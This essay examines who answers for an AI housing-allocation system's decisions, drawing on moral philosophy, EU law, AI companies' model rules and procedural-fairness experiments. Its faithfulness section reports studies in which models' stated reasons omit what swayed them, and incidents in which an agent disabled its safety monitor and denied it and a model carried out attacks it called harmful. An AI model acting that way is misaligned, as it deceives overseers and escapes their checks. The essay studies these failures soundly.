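In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) reach a similar conclusion from Korsgaard's idea that a duty binds everyone who might be on either side of it. A loan applicant who demands a fair hearing has to accept that she would owe one if she worked at the bank. An AI can't trade places with her, so Brand and Nannini think the duty falls on the bank's employee. If he approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, he can tell her only that "the AI said so", and he has become the AI's instrument. Coeckelbergh, Brand and Nannini all assume that an AI cannot itself owe anyone an answer. Someone who disputes that could still want a human to answer until an AI can do so competently.

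A human who answers for an AI doesn't have to describe everything that happened inside it. Coeckelbergh notes that people rarely expect a complete chain of causes. Ana wants to know why living near her sister counted for so little, and a housing officer can explain that without listing the model's parameters.

Finding the officer may be the harder problem. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, those who might have been responsible included the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car and the state that regulated it. If five organisations were involved in moving Ana, each could refer her to the next, so a city would have to decide in advance who answers to her.

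### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An officer who repeats a model's explanation to Ana also needs to know whether it is true. Researchers test this by changing something in the model's input. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention what was altered, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. When the hint was that the user favoured an answer, models acknowledged it about half the time.

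These rates come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. The method of counting can shift such figures by more than ten points, but this gap is about 59 points. If a note in Ana's file saying she was unlikely to appeal had tipped the decision, the system might mention the note in its reasoning but not in its letter to her.

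Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked at whether explanations are useful for predicting what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

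gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 78 per cent with it, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 points, or about 27 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions of its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

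However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A resident who relied on the stated principle would have been badly wrong about how the model would treat her.

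Models' explanations can also leave out the influence of wording. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models the choice of checking safety evidence before launching a product. In borderline cases where a model had skipped the check, describing the evidence as a report it could look for instead of as scattered records changed 48 to 80 per cent of decisions. The models mentioned the wording in only 20 to 68 per cent of their explanations. They also mentioned changes that had not affected their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned an increase in the probability of a problem, but the increase changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. The samples were small, and Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the figures show that these mismatches can happen, but not how often they do.

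The experiment closest to a refusal letter used small open models and quiz questions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to pick an answer from several candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact. Where a complaint was true, Rastogi then added the missing fact to the profile. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seemed to have some effect on the choice. A second group of models showed no clear effect. If Ana's letter said that her file lacked proof of her sister's address, she might find the proof already there, or send it in and learn that it made no difference.

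An AI's admission of fault is not a reliable sign that it will do better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* tested how well six leading models could judge authors' ages from their writing, then told them the real ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most and often admitted to stereotyping, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged texts in separate sessions. The study didn't test whether it would do better on a second attempt after admitting fault.

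Two incidents suggest how much a model's words can differ from its conduct. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed its safety monitor in October 2026 while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same month that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack on a real software project harmful when asked separately, but carried out such attacks in replays of a test.

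*From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* argues that current tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. This is a fair criticism of anyone who draws conclusions from a single run. It is also a problem for Ana, who might ask about her move twice and get two different reasons for it.

People misreport their own reasons too, and a housing officer may not know what swayed him. But an engineer can rerun a model on the same case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with the officer, so the city could check the model's stated reasons more thoroughly than it could check his.

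### When nobody can follow the reasons

Suppose the system concludes from thousands of slight patterns in residents' records that a family with a sick child should have Ana's flat. The conclusion is right, but the engineers can't follow how the system reached it. The system could be completely honest and still be unable to give a reason that a person could assess.

As in Darwall's example of the man and his medicine, advice can rest on trust. The system may tell Ana that she would breathe better across the river, and she can decide whether its record is good enough to believe it. But a letter telling her to hand over her keys by Friday is a demand. According to Darwall, a demand is valid only if we can reasonably expect the person addressed to use her own judgment and accept both the demand and the authority behind it. The system therefore can't require Ana to leave if all it can say is "trust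 me", though it may still advise her to.

Ana needn't be able to follow every step, though. The private in Darwall's example needn't know why the sergeant wants ten push-ups, as long as he can accept her authority to order them. Similarly, Ana might accept a demand without understanding its detailed grounds if she could understand a reason for letting the system make demands of that kind. When a decision is hers alone, such as one about her own health, the system can avoid the problem by only giving advice. The problem is harder to avoid when other people have claims on the same flat.

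Pamuk proposes that governments justify the general rule a system follows by explaining four things: what the system is for, why they chose the measure it optimises, how well they trained it, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens can understand and contest all of this without understanding individual outputs. Pamuk's opening example is "Catch and Revoke", a United States policy from March 2025 under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, newspapers reported 1,400 cancelled visas. If officials had published the phrases the AI looked for, students would have known which posts to delete, but the public would still have had no explanation of why the government was cancelling visas in this way.

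The council could tell Ana that the system ranks families with sick children above single adults, that it gives a certain weight to living near relatives, and that hospital admissions have fallen by a fifth since the council adopted it. She could accept this as a reason to obey, or campaign against the policy. But this doesn't explain why she had to leave when the man upstairs did not. A good rule can give the wrong result in her case, and she would have no way to tell. The council can also offer less justification as the system becomes more capable. If the system's only rule is to do whatever is best in each case, the council has little to defend except the results.

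Another proposal is to appoint human delegates. A housing officer with the power to reverse the system's decisions could hear Ana and take responsibility for the outcome. If the officer can't follow the system's reasons either, Brand and Nannini's objection applies, and he is only signing the system's decision. A stricter arrangement would require him to reverse any decision he couldn't defend to her in terms she could assess. He would then be giving her real reasons of his own.

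But the system may usually be right when a person disagrees with it, as with Ana's inhaler, so an officer who threw out every decision he couldn't explain would throw out many good ones. Losing those seems acceptable when a wrong decision by the system means someone loses their home, and less so when it means a repair visit at an awkward time. Delegates would also need training and access to the system that didn't depend on the company that built it, or they would become the unaccountable experts that Pamuk worries about.

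The remaining proposal is to give Ana an AI advocate that can match the city's system. It could read the whole decision, find the weak points and press her claim at any hour. But she may be no better able to follow her advocate's reasoning than the city's. She would then have to trust a second system she can't check, though it would matter if this one worked for her and she could dismiss it. People rely on lawyers whose arguments they can't judge, and the claims those lawyers present are still their clients' own.

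It is also uncertain how much an advocate could discover. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a record of what a model had done and asked whether a particular change to the model's instructions would alter its behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers tried different agents and settings. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

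The researchers got much better evidence by making the change and running the model again. One model wrongly described what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When they replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with neutral letters, it made the mistake once in 30. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars. The researchers tested the tools mainly on fairly small models, so reading the internal activity of larger ones might be more useful, or even harder. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that an advocate should ask for a right to have the system decide Ana's case again with her sister's address removed, or with no record of how often she complains. That would help her more than access to the system's files.

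Such reruns would show which facts made a difference, but not whether they should have. If Ana's history of complaints had counted against her, the council would have to defend that or stop it. An advocate can therefore supply evidence to the delegate, who still has to answer, and the delegate can apply a rule that the city has defended in public. Together these might give Ana most of what a comprehensible decision would have given her. But a decision might depend on so many small facts that changing any one of them made no difference. If the council could then offer her only the system's record, it would be asking for trust, and on Darwall's account it should treat the system's output as advice.

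### What existing rules require

European law already gives people some of what Ana needs. Tech Policy Press says the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act protect the fairness of both automated decisions and the procedure behind them, which includes human oversight and a right to an explanation.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions, for example in public housing, must provide its own suitable safeguards. The Article may not apply if an official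 genuinely reviews each case, because the decision is then not solely automated, but merely clicking "approve" should not count as review.

On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the firm claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would weigh the firm's interests against hers.

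The judgment links explanation to answering, since the court reasoned that the customer needed the information to express her view and contest the decision. The court also said that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Pamuk's worry applies to this kind of counterfactual explanation, because the customer might learn that moving to another postcode would improve her score without learning why her postcode should count.

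Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap left by the word "solely". It covers decisions an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who is significantly affected and considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A council's system for allocating housing assistance would probably count as high-risk. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, so she would need some other law to get the decision changed.

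It is also doubtful whether Ana could rely on Article 86 before the end of 2027. The article is in a chapter that began to apply in August 2026, but it depends on rules in another chapter to define which systems are high-risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those rules, for the relevant systems, to 2 December 2027.

Both laws direct her demand to the organisation that uses the system, as Coeckelbergh would want. AI companies, by contrast, write rules that tell the model itself whose instructions to follow.

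Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude names three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should give weight to their instructions, generally trusting Anthropic most and users least. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell a user what it can't help her with, so that she can look elsewhere. The constitution also says Claude should be honest about its reasoning and take responsibility for its mistakes. Claude should care about people who are not principals, but treat any instructions from them as information.

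The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command, running from OpenAI through developers to users. Text from other sources, such as emails or web pages, has no authority by default. Under the Spec, a model that may have gone beyond what a user or developer intended should promptly tell them what it did and why, and help them undo the effects if possible. This comes close to admitting fault and making repair. The OpenAI agent that denied removing its monitor did the opposite, so a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

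| Rules | Whose demands count | What they can demand | Who may only benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People whose data an automated decision uses | An explanation and, in many cases, human review | Others it affects, such as Ana's sister |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision based on high-risk AI harms them | An explanation from the organisation that made the decision | People whom the decision affects only indirectly |
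| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, operators and users | Help within set limits, and honesty about Claude's reasoning | People outside the conversation |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, developers and users | Help within set limits, and disclosure of overstepping | People outside the conversation |

If the council builds its housing system on one of these models, the council is the operator or developer. If Ana talks to the system, she is a user and has some protections that the council can't remove. But if an official asks the system to go through 5,000 files and decide who should move, Ana is not part of the conversation, and her letter of complaint is a document in one of the files. Under both sets of rules, the model should treat the demands in her letter as information, as version 2 does, but it should also avoid harming her.

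The companies have a good reason for this. If a model obeyed every document it read, a stranger could take control of it by sending an email. But a model can treat Ana's letter as a claim without obeying it. The rules could require the model to pause the move, pass her complaint to an official with the power to reverse the move, and tell her who that official is.

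## Experiments on whether people value being heard apart from the result

A city that paid officials to hear complaints about its housing system would have less to spend on flats, so residents might reasonably wonder whether being heard is worth the cost. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether people care about having their say even when it doesn't change what they get. They call the chance to state one's case "voice".

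People have a practical reason to want to be heard, because the person deciding might listen and change the result. An experiment that looks for any other reason has to rule out that possibility.

### Speaking after the decision

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value being heard even when it is too late to change the decision. An experimenter set a work target for 179 undergraduates. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, others only afterwards, and the rest had no chance to comment. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the effect of voice.

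The students clearly cared about influence, since they preferred to speak before the decision was made. They also seem to have valued something else about being asked. But the experimenter was far from accountable to them, because nothing they said after the decision could limit what the experimenter did.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed research of this kind and found that fair procedures matter most to people who get a bad result. They also report that procedures affect what people think of an institution more than how satisfied they are with the result. If this holds for Ana, a good hearing might do little to make her like the flat across the river, but it could change her opinion of the council.

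### What people pay to stay in charge

People can rate a procedure as fair without giving anything up. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured what people would give up to keep making a decision themselves. Participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or could leave both choices to the other player. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost the person who chose it. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the other player to hand over the decision.

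At exactly that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have seemed equally good to her. Each option was in effect a lottery with known chances of known payments, and Bartling and colleagues later had the principals put a price on the same lotteries with no decision attached. Suppose a principal valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the one from giving it up at 117. If she had cared only about the payments, she would have given up the decision at a lower level, so she was in effect paying 17 points to keep it. The average gap was about 17 per cent, and most principals placed some value on control.

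This fits the idea that people want some decisions to be theirs, whatever the results. But the principals were also deciding how much someone else would earn, and some of them may have enjoyed that power over another person. They could also settle the matter themselves, whereas under version 3 of Ana's system she can get a hearing and still have her complaint rejected.

### Early reactions to algorithmic decisions

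For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, such as by refusing a loan or a promotion. One participant said sarcastically that an automatic rejection "really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". The title comes from a participant who objected to judging an individual by the success rate of similar people.

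These complaints resemble Ana's, but not everyone made them. One man approved of a loan refusal because it included how much more income the applicant would have needed. Pamuk criticises this kind of explanation because it covers how to comply but not why people should. Another participant doubted that fairness applied to a computer at all, since it only does what someone has told it to do.

Binns and colleagues considered asking whether people had been able to express their views and feelings, a standard question in research on human decisions. They dropped it because people in early tests found it hard to interpret, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the question seemed too human to ask about a computer. They also ran online studies with 325 and 65 people, in which the type of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several types. None of the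 studies varied whether the person in the story could object, so they show what bothers people about such decisions but not how much a hearing would help.

### A hearing before a robot judge

In the first experiment of *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man called John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the stories varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision and whether he got a hearing. In the algorithm versions with a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider.

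On a seven-point scale, readers rated the algorithm's procedure as 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points, and a decision whose steps John could follow raised them by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues then repeated the bail story with 5,086 recruits. The averages below are calculated from their regression results.

| Who decided on bail | Fairness without a hearing | Fairness with a hearing |
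|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing seems to have made the algorithm look fairer by slightly less than it did the judge, but the difference was not statistically significant. So readers saw some point in speaking to a machine. Chen and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that offered a hearing or a decision people could follow might seem as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

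Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why readers preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Whether John felt he had a good chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that they admit nobody can check. Voice could still be important despite the low figure. John got a hearing equally often from both kinds of judge, so readers may have thought he had a similar chance to speak to each.

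The experiment is an imperfect test of whether people value a hearing for its own sake. The story explained that the hearing let the judge or algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions, so readers could have thought it made a correct decision more likely, even though John lost either way. Readers were also judging someone else's treatment rather than their own.

### Appeals against AI hiring

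In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what applicants could do about a rejection. The table shows how much, on average, improving one feature of a system raised the chance that someone chose it.

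| Change to the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
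| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that the value people placed on an appeal hardly changed when the system wrongly rejected more qualified applicants. They had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five percentage points as negligible, and the results for appeals met even a three-point limit. Someone who valued appeals only for correcting mistakes should care about them much more when the system is worse. For example, if appeals rescued half of the people wrongly rejected, they would rescue 5 out of 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent, and 15 when it wrongly rejected 30 per cent.

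This suggests that job seekers want a right to appeal partly for its own sake, but there are other explanations. They may have expected a firm whose system made many mistakes to run a poor appeals process too. They may also have counted up each system's attractive features without considering how those features would affect one another. They did notice the error rates, since they strongly preferred systems with lower ones. The choices were hypothetical, and appeals in the experiment required no time or effort from applicants.

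Job seekers put a low value on the bias check. A check might reveal that a firm rejects too many women, but no rejected woman could use it to have her own application reconsidered. Job seekers put more weight on rights they could use themselves, much as Feinberg emphasised that Jones can claim the money Smith owes him. However, the appeal in this experiment went to a human, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would value an appeal that an AI decided.

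Willingness to use a system is a poor measure of whether people accept it. About 8 per cent of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Similarly, Ana may keep dealing with the city's system because she needs somewhere to live, even if she doesn't accept it.

### People who prefer the machine or don't mind it

Jung's master's thesis, a study of 336 people, found no significant difference in how fair they thought an algorithm and a human were, and they trusted the algorithm more. A study of that size could easily miss a gap as small as the one Chen and colleagues found. But other researchers have also found that people sometimes prefer automated decisions, as Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) did for university admissions. How fair people think an algorithm is also depends on the kind of decision. In an experiment by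 Min Kyung Lee (2018), people thought algorithms were less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating staff, but about equally fair at scheduling work.

A large minority may not object to automated assessment even when most people do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of respondents found automated screening of job applications unacceptable, and 56 per cent objected to automated risk scores for parole. By contrast, one participant in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) thought it disrespectful for an AI to ask a person questions at all.

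Someone who prefers an algorithm may still care about being heard. If officials have ignored her complaints because of her accent, she may expect a machine to give them more weight. Two studies that Wang and colleagues discuss suggest people can care more about the chance to object than about having a human involved. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued being able to contest an automated loan decision, but adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. But the job seekers cared a great deal about having a human decide. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the human in their study made the decision, whereas the one in Yurrita's study only supervised.

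### A show of listening

Suppose the council runs its own experiment. In half the city, officials read every complaint and can reverse a move. In the other half, a program sends the same sympathetic replies at the same speed, but nobody reads the complaints and they can't change a decision. The council compares only residents whose complaints would have failed under either system. Unless they discover the difference, the two groups have had the same experience, so they should give the same ratings.

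High ratings therefore can't establish that a system answers to people. Lind and colleagues' students rated a procedure as fairer if they could comment, even when their comments came too late to matter. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), which found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. A designer could see such results as an easy way to make version 2 more popular. If version 2 chose its replies by their effect on satisfaction, it might come to use this method without anyone suggesting it.

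But people who are satisfied with a show of listening may still want to be listened to. Someone who is happy with a forged painting usually believes it is genuine. The council could find out more by describing both systems to residents in advance and asking whether they would pay £5 a month more in rent for the one with real listening. If most said yes, that would show they want more than the feeling of being heard. If most said no, they would at least have chosen the cheaper system knowingly, unlike the residents in the secret experiment.

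### What these findings can and can't settle

The experiments give fairly good evidence that many people want a say partly for reasons other than the result, so being heard is part of a good life as those people see it. A welfarist who thinks standing matters only for the good it does therefore has reason to count being heard among the benefits a city provides. However, a convincing show of listening might provide much of the same benefit.

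Whether anyone has standing is a separate question. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say they study perceptions of justice, not what justice is. A woman brought up to believe that her husband should manage her money may rate his decisions as fair, but she still has a claim to her own wages. People can also want a say that nobody owes them. A football fan may care more about who manages his club than about where he lives. A father may badly want to choose his adult daughter's husband, but that gives him no claim over her marriage.

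Darwall denies that a claim is justified just because people make or accept it, as Isern-Mas and Gomila note in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* (2020). They disagree with him, arguing that the legitimacy of moral norms comes from how people actually make demands and respond to them. If they are right, evidence about people's behaviour could bear on who has standing to make demands. But it would have to be evidence about real demands and how others respond to them, which a job seeker's choice between two imaginary hiring systems doesn't provide.

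Attitudes might also matter indirectly, because the argument that version 2 wrongs Ana relies partly on the judgment that the officials wrong a missing woman when they correctly predict her vote and add it to the count. If most people, after thinking carefully, saw nothing wrong with what the officials did, a defender of the argument would have to explain why. Researchers could test this by describing the case and asking whether the officials wronged her. The experiments on hearings and appeals did not test it, because they asked what seemed fair or which system people preferred, and someone can think a procedure is unfair without thinking it wronged anybody.
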